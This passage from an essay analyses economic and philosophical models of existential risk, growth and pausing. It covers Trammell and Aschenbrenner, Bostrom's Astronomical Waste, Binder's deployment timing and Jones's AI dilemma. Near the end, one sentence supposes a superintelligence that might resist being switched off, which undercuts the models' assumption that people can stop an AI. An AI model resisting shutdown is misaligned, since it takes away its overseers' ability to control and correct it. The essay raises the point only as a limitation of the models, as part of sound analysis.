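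Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept this conclusion, writing that whenever ζ is above zero, complete stagnation is "always the safest path of all". This follows from the equation, which sets the hazard to zero if nobody is developing anything and so leaves out the risk from nuclear weapons that already exist.

In Jones's model, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe it, a planner with γ above 1 would eventually choose to stop growth even if she cared mainly about consumption. Each new discovery adds less to people's welfare as they get richer, while the chance that it kills them stays the same. But in a more general model, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that stopping is best only under very exact assumptions.

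Jones's 2016 paper also contains a more detailed model in which inventors can work on safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* says that growth isn't harmful in that model but competes with safety for inventors. It concludes that safety may deserve more attention than faster growth, while Aschenbrenner drew quite a different lesson from a similar model. Both models imply that richer societies should spend more on safety, but they differ over whether we should get richer faster or spend more on safety now.

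Policy can change how speed affects risk. Once the planner has begun making sacrifices, a brief acceleration lowers total risk if ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the values in the numerical example. This is because some safety measures protect against many dangers at once. A system that monitors sewage for new pathogens works equally well whether one laboratory is experimenting or fifty are, so each dollar spent on it reduces more risk when the experiments happen at the same time. Protective equipment doesn't have this advantage, because every laboratory needs its own.

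Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their equation exaggerates how much safety measures can be shared, and they expect the result to fail in other plausible models. The generous threshold also applies only once sacrifices begin, which in their numerical example is still about 25 years away. Until then, the threshold is 1. They can remove this delay with a small change to the hazard function, but without that change, the example offers little reassurance about accelerating dangerous research today.

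### The safest rate of growth

A real civilization faces both kinds of danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say in the abstract of their December 2025 revision that the growth rate that minimizes cumulative risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Faster growth makes people both richer and safer up to that rate, but beyond it they have to choose between more wealth and more safety.

2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, quotes the paper's explanation. Faster growth reduces state risk by shortening the time spent in a dangerous state, but it increases transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. The safest growth rate may then be finite, but "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive".

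Suppose that civilization must complete a set of dangerous discoveries to reach safety, and that it faces a hazard of 0.1% a year from existing weapons until then. Suppose also that ζ is 2, and that the discoveries would add 0.1 to cumulative risk if people spread them over a century. If they take T years, the cumulative risk is

0.001 × T + 10 / T

Taking 100 years gives the highest probability of survival, 82%. Taking 50 or 200 years would lower it to 78%. But if the hazard from existing weapons were 0.01% a year, the best choice would be about 316 years, and the probability of survival would be 94%.

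The safest growth rate is positive in both cases, but in the second it is less than a third as high. The revised paper's claim therefore counts against stopping growth permanently but is compatible with slowing it a great deal. It is also compatible with a pause, since people who resume development later still reach safety.

### Does the danger ever pass?

The argument against a permanent halt depends on growth eventually leading to safety. This is the time of perils hypothesis, that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity gets through the present period. Sagan, Ord and the philosopher Derek Parfit all held some version of it. The philosopher David Thorstad has objected that its supporters mostly assert it without a strong defence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that this has been true so far, and they offer the Kuznets curve as the missing defence. Thorstad criticized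 the model in an earlier draft of their paper, and they believe the present model withstands his criticism.

The hypothesis greatly affects the value of reducing risk. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is one in six this century, as Ord estimates, and stays the same in every later century. Civilization would then last about five more centuries on average, and eliminating this century's risk would add only one more. But if the risk disappears after this century, eliminating this century's risk raises the chance of an unlimited future from 83% to 100%.

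The case for a halt depends just as much on whether the time of perils ends. Ord's estimates imply that a halted civilization would face a risk of 0.3% to 3.6% a century, so it could expect to last between about 2,800 and 33,000 years. If the time of perils never ends, that is far better than carrying on at a risk of one in six a century, with an expected five centuries left. If it does end, carrying on gives a good chance of a future much longer than 33,000 years.

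Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that someone who wants to maximize the chance of an unlimited future should act as if the danger will pass, even without knowing whether it will. Faster growth helps if the danger passes, and it can't make catastrophe more likely if the danger never passes, because catastrophe is then inevitable. The reasoning is valid, but it gives no weight to a long but finite future. Someone who thinks the danger will probably never pass, and who would value another 33,000 years, has a good reason to reject the argument.

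The Kuznets curve makes the time of perils hypothesis more plausible, because it shows that such a period could result from people's familiar tendency to buy more safety as they get richer, without special assumptions about future inventions. But in the model, civilization can survive indefinitely only if γ is greater than 1 and β is greater than α. Economists have estimated γ from people's ordinary economic decisions, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider values between 1 and 2 well supported. Nobody can estimate α and β in the same way, because there are no past existential catastrophes to learn from. Their values might also change, for instance if a future invention were much harder to defend against than anything before it.

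### Governments that pay too little for safety

The most damaging criticism of the model is that it assumes a single planner for the whole world, who would have no reason to build nuclear weapons because there would be nobody to use them against. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that if countries could solve their problems of conflict and coordination, they could have both high consumption and very low risk. If they can't, getting richer won't by itself make them safe, because governments will keep funding dangerous technology for fear that a rival will conquer them. Another participant agreed, adding that such a simple model probably shouldn't influence anyone's beliefs very much.

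Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that policy need not be perfect for growth to bring a safety benefit, as long as governments eventually balance the cost of safety measures against their value. In their view, a slowdown would reduce cumulative risk only if policy failure were severe and lasting enough to outweigh this benefit. They acknowledge that Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley have argued that present policy is far from optimal, even for a government that cares little about the distant future.

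Whether the failure is that severe depends on its form. Suppose the world consists of ten equal countries, and each will pay only a tenth of what the planner would for safety, because it counts only the benefit to its own people. With the other values in the numerical example unchanged, the hazard peaks about eighty years later, at roughly 0.9% a year, and the probability of surviving indefinitely falls from 65% to about 10%. Faster growth would still help, because people would buy more safety as they got richer. But at any time in the next two thousand years or so, a civilization that halted today would be more likely to still exist than one that kept growing.

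Growth could make an arms race worse, because richer countries can afford more weapons as well as more safety. The history of nuclear weapons doesn't clearly show whether growth raises or lowers risk. The number of warheads rose for four decades and then fell, which looks a little like a Kuznets curve. But the largest reductions began while the Soviet economy was stagnating, which we wouldn't expect if safety were a luxury that countries buy more of as they get richer.

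Safety may also depend on how long people have had to work on it. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, the passage of time alone does not improve safety, though they grant that accelerating technology can be disastrous if safety improves over time independently of technology. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company that can spend its computing power on safety research. Slowing down alone is not enough, but if the company first builds up knowledge about safety and then follows its original development path after a delay, the probability of catastrophe in one scenario falls from 75% to 8%. These figures rely on a forecasting group's judgments and on the assumption that safety research is at least moderately productive, though nobody has measured how productive it is.

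Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their paper is not an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies. In their model, a ban on a dangerous production method is one of the sacrifices that lower x, and growth reduces risk largely because it leads to strict regulation sooner.

### Long lives and infinite horizons

A civilization that faces any constant hazard, however small, has zero probability of surviving forever, so judging civilizations by that probability treats very different futures as equal. With a hazard of 1% a year, a civilization lasts a century on average. With a hazard of one in a million a year, it lasts a million years on average, about as long as a typical hominin species.

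Trammell and Aschenbrenner recognize that this problem arises when γ is below 1. People then keep valuing extra consumption so highly that the hazard never falls to zero, and growth can shorten the expected life of civilization. If γ were 0.5 in their numerical example, the hazard would settle at 0.5% a year, and civilization could expect to last about two hundred years from then on. If growth had halted when the hazard was 0.1% a year, civilization could have expected to last a thousand years.

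When γ is above 1, growth gives some chance of an unlimited future. No constant hazard can match that over an infinite horizon, but a low enough one can over any finite horizon. If a halted civilization's hazard stayed at the level implied by the specialists' forecasts for nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, the civilization could expect to last about 5,000 years. At the superforecasters' level, it could expect to last about 100,000. Someone who cares mainly about the next few thousand years could reasonably prefer halting to growth with a 35% chance of self-destruction. For someone who cares equally about every future century, the 65% chance of an unlimited future is worth far more.

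## What would lasting stagnation forgo, and by whose values is that a loss?

The value of the later centuries of an unlimited future depends on what they would contain. Bostrom's 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*, which is about what is lost by developing technology late, is the best-known attempt to quantify that value.

### What delay costs

A civilization that settled other solar systems could support worthwhile lives with starlight that now goes unused. Bostrom estimated how many lives each century of delay loses. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about 10¹³ stars. Machines built around one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so each star could run 10²⁵ simulated minds and the supercluster 10³⁸. If a life lasts a century, a century of delay loses about 10³⁸ lives. For readers who doubt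 that simulated minds are possible, he also calculated the loss assuming ten billion ordinary humans around each star, and found that every second of delay loses more than ten trillion lives.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, though this looks like an argument for hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, and a delay only removes time from the beginning. If the future would otherwise last a billion years, starting ten million years late loses 1% of it, which is also the expected loss from one extra percentage point of existential risk. The real span is longer, so he considered a one-point reduction in risk worth a delay of over 10 million years. *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes his line that, for people who count all lives equally, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

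The ten-million-year figure accounts for lost time but not for the risk of natural extinction during the delay. At a natural extinction rate of 1 in 870,000 a year, a civilization's chance of survival would fall by one percentage point in about 8,700 years, and it would almost certainly not last the full ten million. The longest sensible delay is therefore about a thousandth of what the wasted starlight alone would allow.

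*Astronomical Waste* therefore supports accepting very long delays but not permanent stagnation. Waiting a million years loses a thousandth of a billion-year future, while a permanent halt loses nearly all of it. Supporters of a century-long pause and opponents of a permanent ban can both cite the essay accurately.

### When moving everything later loses nothing

Bostrom's calculation assumes that civilization will end on a date set by nature, when the stars burn out. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord asks what happens if the date depends on us. He plots the value humanity produces each year, so the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. Advancing all progress by a year shifts the curve one year to the left.

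If the end date stays fixed, humanity skips a year at today's level and gains a year at the final level. If the end comes a year earlier too, humanity skips the same year and gains nothing in exchange. For an advance of d years, the change in total value is approximately

(v_end − v_now) × d if the end date is fixed

−v_now × d if the end date moves with progress

where v_now and v_end are the values produced per year now and at the end. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord compares the second case to skipping an early track on an album that keeps improving. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

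A delay has the opposite effects. Suppose that humanity produces 1 unit of value a year now and will produce 10 a year at the end. If the end date is fixed, a ten-year pause loses 90 units, because ten years at 1 unit replace ten years at 10. If the end also comes ten years later, the pause gains 10 units, because humanity gets ten extra years at today's level and everything else still happens, ten years later.

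The dying Sun or a large asteroid would end civilization on a fixed date, regardless of progress. Ord lists nuclear war, exhausted resources and accumulated bureaucracy as ends that progress might bring closer. He doesn't say which kind is more likely, and he stresses that he isn't arguing against progress. He complains that historians and economists have carefully documented how progress improved people's lives without asking whether it also shortens the time humanity has left.

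Either way, the effect of timing is small. If humanity lasts a million years, mostly near the final level, the future is worth about ten million units, and the 90 units a pause might lose are less than a thousandth of a percent of that. Ord finds that advancing progress by a year is then worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving the near future, and he thinks the improvement in survival would be much easier to achieve. He allows an exception when an advance skips some of the risk along with the time, as the ten-year leap does in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example. The small gain in survival would then matter far more than the ten years themselves.

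Ord's argument is about small shifts, and he says it doesn't directly undermine the claim that progress is better than stasis. A permanent halt would keep value at today's level instead of letting it rise, which could be better or worse. Suppose a later invention were certain to kill everyone in 500 years. If humanity averaged 10 units of value a year until then, progress would yield 5,000 units, while a halted civilization that lasted 870,000 years at 1 unit a year would yield 870,000. But if progress had even a small chance of leading to a very long future instead, its expected value could easily be higher.

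### Permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* divides existential catastrophes into four classes. In the first, humanity goes extinct early. In the second, which he calls permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, meaning economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. In the third, it reaches maturity in a hopelessly flawed way, for instance by replacing itself with machines that have no conscious experience. In the fourth, it reaches maturity in good condition and then ruins its prospects.

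Permanent stagnation could come from a collapse with no recovery, an endless cycle of collapses, or a plateau where progress levels off far below technological maturity. A deliberate permanent halt would be a plateau. One of Bostrom's examples of a plateau is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change.

On this classification, a permanently stagnant world is not an OK outcome, so maxipok favours any gamble with some chance of success over it. But this follows from how an OK outcome is defined, and doesn't show that stagnation is bad. Bostrom says that "purely descriptive criteria" specify extinction and permanent stagnation, and that it isn't a conceptual truth that existential catastrophes are bad. Permanent stagnation would include both a society of healthy, free and peaceful people who stopped inventing things in 2100 and a few starving survivors of a nuclear war.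 Someone can understand the definition and still prefer the peaceful society to a mature civilization, and the definition gives them no reason to change their mind.

Bostrom considers lasting stagnation a loss because mature technology could produce astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives. His argument depends on how much we value those lives. He acknowledges that people will dispute some of the judgments involved, including how to value fundamental changes to human nature.

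The label also applies only if the stagnation is permanent, and Bostrom thinks a plateau becomes less likely to hold the longer the period considered. Eventually people will resume progress or collapse. Suppose a halted civilization has a 1% chance each century of starting again. If it faces only a natural extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 a year, it has about a 99% chance of restarting before it dies out, so the halt will probably be what Bostrom calls a brief delay. If it also faces the 0.02% annual risk implied by the specialists' forecasts for nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, extinction is about twice as likely as a restart to come first. How much a halt forgoes therefore depends on which weapons it leaves in place and on how firmly people enforce it.

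### Betting a safe world against a larger one

Suppose that the halt really is permanent and that humanity has one chance to choose between it and a dangerous advance. A halted civilization of ten billion people with an extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 a year would last 870,000 years on average. It could expect

10¹⁰ × 870,000 = 8.7 × 10¹⁵ life-years

For the successful advance, Bostrom's most cautious estimate is a billion people living on Earth for a billion years, which is 10¹⁸ life-years. If a failed advance is worth nothing, the gamble has the higher expected total whenever the chance of success is above

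8.7 × 10¹⁵ / 10¹⁸ = 0.87%

So someone who wants to maximize expected life-years should accept a 99% chance of extinction. Bostrom's larger estimates make the required chance of success very much smaller:

| Successful future | Life-years | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| A billion people on Earth for a billion years | 10¹⁸ | 0.87% |
| Biological humans throughout the accessible universe | 10³⁴ | About 1 in 10¹⁸ |
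| Simulated minds throughout the accessible universe | 10⁵⁴ | About 1 in 10³⁸ |

In the first row, the successful civilization has a tenth as many people as the halted one, and its only advantage is that it lasts more than a thousand times as long. If the halted civilization could cut its total hazard to 1 in 100 million a year, the two would be equal and there would be no reason to gamble. At the specialists' higher rate, the halted civilization could expect to last only about 5,000 years, and a 0.005% chance of success would be enough to justify the gamble.

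The case for gambling rests on three premises that each look reasonable: lives matter equally no matter when people live them, twice as many good lives are twice as good, and under uncertainty we should weigh each outcome by its probability. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of these premises.

The total view measures how good an outcome is by adding up everyone's wellbeing. However good a guaranteed utopia is, the total view prefers some gamble with a vanishingly small chance of something larger. Forethought's *The Saturation View* lists this "fanaticism" among the view's main problems, and many people will think it is reason enough to reject the view. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy and free people, with war and nearly all suffering gone. The paper judges that no possible future is good enough to justify giving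 up this utopia for a gamble with a 99.9% risk of painless extinction. It also reports straw polls in which most people refused a 50% risk of death in return for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences, although they may have refused simply because they didn't want to die.

These intuitions count against the gamble, but they support a halt less strongly than they seem to. A civilization that halted at today's level of technology would still have today's poverty and diseases, unless it could remove them with existing technology. People might reasonably take a larger risk to escape these problems than to improve on a utopia.

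Even a firm believer in the total view should accept another objection, a practical one. The calculation assumes that the attempt can't be made later. If a thousand years of preparation could raise the chance of success from 1% to 2%, waiting would nearly double the expected value of the future, while natural hazards over that time would reduce it by only about 0.1%. By the reasoning of *Astronomical Waste*, someone who accepts a 99% risk today must believe that later attempts would be no safer, or that nobody would ever make them.

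Discounting gives less weight to later welfare, so a gamble on growth needs more than a very small chance of success to be worthwhile. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* considers a future in which the population stays constant and incomes grow by 1% a year. This future is worth about 19,000 years of life for the present population at a discount rate of 0.05% a year, but only 95 years at 1.4%. A future with no growth would be worth about 2,000 years at the lower rate and 71 years at the higher one. Giving up a safe halt to gamble on growth would then require a chance of success of about 10% at the lower rate and 75% at the higher one.

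Those odds are much more ordinary, but they depend entirely on the choice of discount rate. Ord rejects discounting welfare merely because it comes later. He cites experimental evidence that people are roughly indifferent to when someone else receives a benefit, whatever they prefer for themselves. Discounting for the chance that humanity won't be around is legitimate, but the hazard rate in the life-years comparison already accounts for that.

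### People who never exist

Nearly all the loss in these calculations consists of the lives of people who would never exist. On an impersonal view, failing to create good lives is a loss, but on a person-affecting view it harms nobody, so stagnation is bad only if it makes life worse for people who exist or will exist anyway.

Bostrom considered such a view in *Astronomical Waste*. If nobody then alive would survive to enjoy the settlement of space, he wrote, sudden extinction would mainly cut about forty years from each of six billion lives. He thought preventing it would then be very important, but not overwhelmingly more important than tackling poverty or disease. If people then alive might live long enough to benefit, they would have a strong interest in reaching advanced technology soon as well as safely.

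The person-affecting view therefore leads to almost the opposite conclusion from the impersonal view about how long a halt should last. In *Astronomical Waste*, a halt of two hundred years is trivial and a permanent one is a disaster. For people alive today, the two are about equally bad, since without better medicine they will all die before even the shorter one ends. Counting later generations hardly changes this. Which people are born depends on what their parents do, so a halted civilization and an advancing one would soon contain entirely different people. As long as their lives are worth living, people in the halted civilization can't complain that they would have been better off if technology had advanced.

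The view doesn't necessarily favour caution, either. Bostrom adopts it in his 2026 paper on superintelligence and finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. Häggström points out in *full speed ahead* that under some settings of Bostrom's model, the best choice is to launch immediately despite a 95% risk of doom. He finds this focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work emphasized the far future. But the 2026 paper doesn't contradict that work, because the two rely on different values to determine what is best. Bostrom had planned to include an impersonal analysis but left it out for length, and he warns that a final judgment would have to consider other factors.

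People can also care about the future without adding up lives. The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes, proposed that we owe loyalty to the human future as a vast shared project, which includes the pursuit of a better society, scientific knowledge, art and cultural traditions, and people's hopes for their grandchildren. Extinction would end all of it, while permanent stagnation would end much of the scientific part but still let people make their society more just, write books and raise children. Bostrom says that an existential catastrophe would end the project or drastically curtail it. That is plausible for a collapse but seems too strong for a prosperous plateau. Someone with Adams's values could consistently think stagnation a real loss and still not accept a large risk of extinction to avoid it.

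### Limits on value and aversion to risk

Suppose that value rises with life-years only up to a ceiling, that a successful advance is sure to reach the ceiling, and that the halted civilization may die out before reaching it. With a ceiling of 10¹⁷ life-years, the gamble is worth taking only if its chance of success is at least 8.7%. The required chance rises to about 59% with a ceiling of 10¹⁶ and about 94% with a ceiling of 10¹⁵. The size of the accessible universe no longer matters once humanity could reach the ceiling without it.

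A ceiling on value captures the intuition that a very good world doesn't need to be a billion times larger, but nobody knows where to put it. *Beyond Existential Risk* also argues that if the ceiling applies to everything of value in the universe, the right decision for us depends on how many happy people lived in ancient times or live on other planets, which seems irrelevant. And if there are already a great many, anything humans add makes only a small difference. Over small differences, a smooth curve that levels off is nearly straight, so someone who believes in a limit could end up gambling much as the total view recommends.

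*The Saturation View*, a draft theory that William MacAskill developed with Christian Tarsney, limits value in another way. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* explains it with a map of possible experiences, where the first lives in a region brighten it a lot and similar lives add less and less. This would greatly reduce the value of filling galaxies with near-copies of one happy life. But it could also count against stagnation, because a civilization that lived much the same way for 870,000 years would keep brightening the same regions. It's unclear whether new kinds of worthwhile life require new technology. The Cosmos Institute essay objects that MacAskill designed the map to produce the moral judgments he already held. If so, the map can't independently support them.

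Risk aversion also makes the gamble less attractive, but moderate risk aversion doesn't outweigh the value of the largest possible futures. Suppose a decision-maker values each outcome by the square root of its life-years, so that a future a hundred times larger counts as ten times better. The chance of success needed for a future of 10¹⁸ life-years then rises from 0.87% to about 8%. For a future of 10³⁴ life-years, it is still only about one in a billion.

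Extreme risk aversion doesn't help much either. The maximin rule is to choose the option with the best worst case. Bostrom remarks that since nobody can eliminate existential risk, maximin implies that we should all start partying as if there were no tomorrow. A halted civilization could also die tomorrow, so early extinction is the worst case whether or not people halt, and comparing worst cases doesn't settle which to choose.

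### Futures that contain vast suffering

A civilization that spread through space could also create far more suffering than a halted one ever could, for instance if cruel people gained control of it. *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines an "infernotopia", in which someone has used all the resources of the solar system to support beings who live very long lives of excruciating pain. The paper considers it plausible that making such a world ten times larger would make it ten times worse, even if making a utopia ten times larger would not make it ten times better.

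If how good the future can be has an upper limit near common-sense utopia, but how bad it can be has no limit, then the worst possible future would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best is good, because about 10²² star systems are within reach. Any chance above one in 10²² of that worst future would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. *Beyond Existential Risk* treats this as a reason to doubt theories that put an upper limit on value. A permanent halt wouldn't satisfy such a theory either, because the chance that people would one day restart progress is surely far higher than one in 10²². Anyone who refuses to let tiny chances of a vast good decide the matter should treat tiny chances of a vast evil the same way.

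Suppose that 10% of otherwise successful advances lead to futures of 10¹⁸ life-years of misery, and that misery is as bad as a good life is good. The chance of success needed to justify advancing then rises only from 0.87% to about 1.1%. Halting would be preferable at every level of extinction risk only if misery were almost as likely as happiness. But many people think that a year of agony is much worse than a year of happiness is good. If a year of misery counts ten times as much as a year of happiness, a 10% chance of misery outweighs a 90% chance of happiness, and permanent stagnation would be better than even an advance that was certain not to cause extinction.

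## How long is it worth delaying one risky technology?

The break-even time compares introducing a dangerous technology now with doing without it. A society can also introduce the technology later, and the best date depends on how quickly it becomes safer.

### The best moment to stop waiting

In 2021, Damon Binder proposed a way to find that date, using what Bostrom calls a minimalist timing model. Binder had superintelligence in mind, but the reasoning applies to any technology that is dangerous to introduce and then protects people from other dangers.

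Humanity comes through safely if it survives the wait and deployment then succeeds. Let h be the hazard rate during the wait, p₀ the risk of catastrophe if people deployed the technology today, and k the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. If they deploy after t years, the probability of coming through is

e^(−ht) × (1 − p₀e^(−kt))

Suppose that the deployment risk has fallen to p. Another year of waiting reduces it by about kp. The same year carries a chance h of catastrophe, which makes a difference only if deployment would have succeeded, so the cost is about h(1 − p). The gain shrinks as p falls, and the best moment to deploy is when the gain equals the cost:

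kp = h(1 − p)

p = h / (h + k)

With h at 0.1% a year and k at 10% a year, the threshold is 0.001 / 0.101, or about 1%. A technology that starts with a 20% risk reaches it after

t = ln(0.20 / 0.0099) / 0.10 ≈ 30 years

In the first year, waiting cuts the deployment risk by 1.9 percentage points and adds less than 0.1 points of risk from the delay itself. By the thirtieth year, the yearly reduction and the yearly added risk are both about 0.1 points. Deploying then gives a 96% probability of surviving, compared with 80% for deploying at once.

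If natural extinction at 1 in 870,000 a year were the only danger, the threshold would be about 1 in 87,000 and the wait about 98 years. That hazard is 870 times lower than 0.1% a year, but the wait is only about three times as long, because the deployment risk halves every seven years and soon little of it remains. A rough estimate of h is therefore often good enough. In this example, overestimating the time available is the worse mistake. Waiting 98 years when the hazard is really 0.1% a year lowers the chance of survival from 96% to 91%, while waiting only 30 years when it is really 1 in 870,000 lowers the chance by about one percentage point.

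The table gives the best wait for a technology that starts with a 20% risk:

| Annual fall in deployment risk (k) | Hazard 0.01% a year | Hazard 0.1% a year | Hazard 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 301 years | 79 years | None |
| 10% | 53 years | 30 years | 8 years |
| 50% | 14 years | 9 years | 5 years |

These figures assume that the technology removes all of the background hazard. If it removes only half of a 0.1% hazard, h in the threshold becomes 0.05% and the wait in the main example rises from 30 years to 37. If it removes none, people who care only about survival should wait as long as the deployment risk keeps falling.

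A government may also face more danger than humanity does. If it sees a 1% annual chance of being destroyed in a nuclear war, it will deploy the technology after eight years, when the technology's risk has fallen to 9%, although humanity would do better to wait 30 years. Binder therefore worried that publishing a safety technique could backfire by making the technology just safe enough for a frightened government to use. That government would have reached its threshold within a few years anyway, so publishing does the most harm if the crisis would have passed by then.

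### When safety work slows down or stops

The assumption that risk falls steadily matters more than the estimate of the hazard. If the risk falls by 1% a year instead of 10%, the best wait is 79 years, and it raises the probability of survival only from 80% to 84%. With a 20% risk and a 0.1% hazard, waiting is worthwhile only if the risk falls by more than 0.4% of its value each year.

Suppose that safety work cuts the risk from 20% to 5% over 14 years and then stops making progress. If the stall is permanent, people should deploy immediately, because waiting adds risk without reducing any. If progress will resume at the old rate after ten years, they should wait, because waiting gives them a 96% chance of survival, compared with 95% if they deploy immediately. Waiting is worthwhile for stalls of up to about 25 years. But people in the middle of a stall can't easily tell how long it will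 last, and the model assumes that they know how the risk will change over time.

If the background hazard is constant, deploying eventually is always better in the model, however dangerous the technology remains, because never deploying makes eventual extinction certain. This doesn't hold if the hazard keeps falling. On the earlier path, where the hazard starts at 0.1% and shrinks by 1% of its value each year, a civilization that never deploys has about a 90% chance of surviving human-made dangers. A technology whose risk stayed at 20% would then be worth giving up for good, ignoring natural hazards.

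### How long to run a profitable but dangerous AI

Survival is the only goal in Binder's model, but people also want new technologies because they make life better. Charles Jones, who also devised the Russian roulette model of growth, works out how much danger faster economic growth can justify (Jones 2023, *The A.I. Dilemma*, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024).

He imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% for every year it runs, with a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to run it and then switches it off. To keep the mathematics simple, he assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that survivors enjoy the higher consumption from then on.

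Running the AI for one more year increases consumption by a fraction g and costs everyone their lives with probability δ. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Society should keep running the AI as long as δ × v is below g, and stop when

v = g / δ

In the United States, people's willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000. Consumption per person is about $40,000, so v is roughly 6. With g at 10% and δ at 1%, the AI should run until v reaches 10. As people get richer, v rises, and how fast it rises depends on γ, the measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

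| γ | Years of running the AI | Increase in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

When γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar, and consumption must grow 55-fold to raise v from 6 to 10. When γ is 2, doubling consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar by three quarters, and a 57% increase in consumption is enough. When γ is 1.5, the value in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's numerical example, the same formula gives a run of about eight years and a total risk of about 8%.

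If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5, which is already below 6, and society should never switch the AI on, whichever of these values γ has. Jones says he made up both risk figures, so the gap between 40 years and none shows how sensitive the answer is to the assumed risk, and it would be a mistake to treat either result as advice.

How much unlimited wealth is worth also depends on γ. If γ is 2 and a year at today's American consumption is worth 6, a year at infinite consumption is worth only 7, so a person should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of death to get the richer life. If γ is 1, the value of a year rises without limit as consumption grows, and infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain death.

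People with different incomes will disagree about the AI even if they agree about the danger. With γ at 2, a year of life for someone who consumes half the American average is worth about 2.5 years of their consumption. At an annual risk of 2%, the average American should refuse to run the AI, but this person would want to run it for about five years.

The main exception to Jones's cautious results is an AI that helps people live longer. People gain less from extra consumption as they get richer, but a longer life is the same kind of good as the one they are risking. Suppose AI halved the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200. People who valued every year equally would accept a one-off risk of death of up to 50%. If they discounted later years at 1% a year, the limit would be 25%.

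### Adding ordinary growth and a pause

In Jones's simple model, the economy stops growing when the AI is off, which makes the AI look more valuable than it is. *'The AI Dilemma'* (Tom Houlden, 2024), a follow-up for effective altruists, adds 2% annual growth without AI. In the case where this mattered most, the best length of time to run the AI fell from 37 years to 15, and in another case the AI was no longer worth switching on. The effect was modest in the other cases, because 2% growth adds little when extra consumption loses its value quickly.

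Houlden then considered a six-month pause before deployment, during which researchers cut the AI's annual risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The AI would raise growth to 30% a year, so waiting delayed large economic gains. The pause was worthwhile only if extra consumption lost its value slowly and either the discount rate was low or the pause achieved the larger risk reduction. At best, it raised the discounted value of the future by 3.27%, while the losses in other cases were around 0.4%.

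A pause is worth less to the societies that are most cautious about the AI, because they would run it only briefly and so benefit little from a lower annual risk. Cutting an annual risk from 1% to 0.9% lowers the total risk of extinction by about 2.7 percentage points if the AI runs for 40 years, but by only about 0.4 points if it runs for four and a half.

Houlden also tried to calculate the best length for a pause, assuming that the risk fell by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. The published results favoured a pause in only a few cases. In August 2025 he reported that his code had stopped at local optima, dates that were better than those just before and after but not the best overall. The corrected code reveals worthwhile pauses, so the original table is not good evidence against pausing.

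Both authors assume that people can switch the AI off and that doing so ends the danger. This assumption fits a hazardous industrial process better than a superintelligence that might resist being switched off, or a discovery that others could copy.

### Timing for people alive today

Bostrom's 2026 paper on superintelligence is structured much like Binder's, but it takes a person-affecting view, so the main danger of waiting is ordinary death. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could develop medicine to prevent most of those deaths.

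He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes that everyone's death rate would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

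(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%, but that limit depends heavily on the medical gains. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average person's remaining life, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then lets people wait while safety improves. Let m₀ be the death rate before launch (2.5% a year), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (0.07%), and r the rate at which the launch risk falls. The best time to launch is when the risk has dropped to

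p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the threshold is about 19%. Applying the formula to several starting risks gives these delays:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9 years | 4 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years |

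When safety improves very slowly, it is often best to launch the technology immediately, because people would die waiting for small improvements. The best delay is also short when safety improves very quickly, because the work is soon done. The longest delays are worthwhile when safety improves at a moderate pace and the starting risk is high.

A technology with a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year should be delayed about 30 years in Binder's example but only eight months here. The difference comes almost entirely from the loss from waiting, which is 0.1% a year for humanity and 2.5% a year for the average person.

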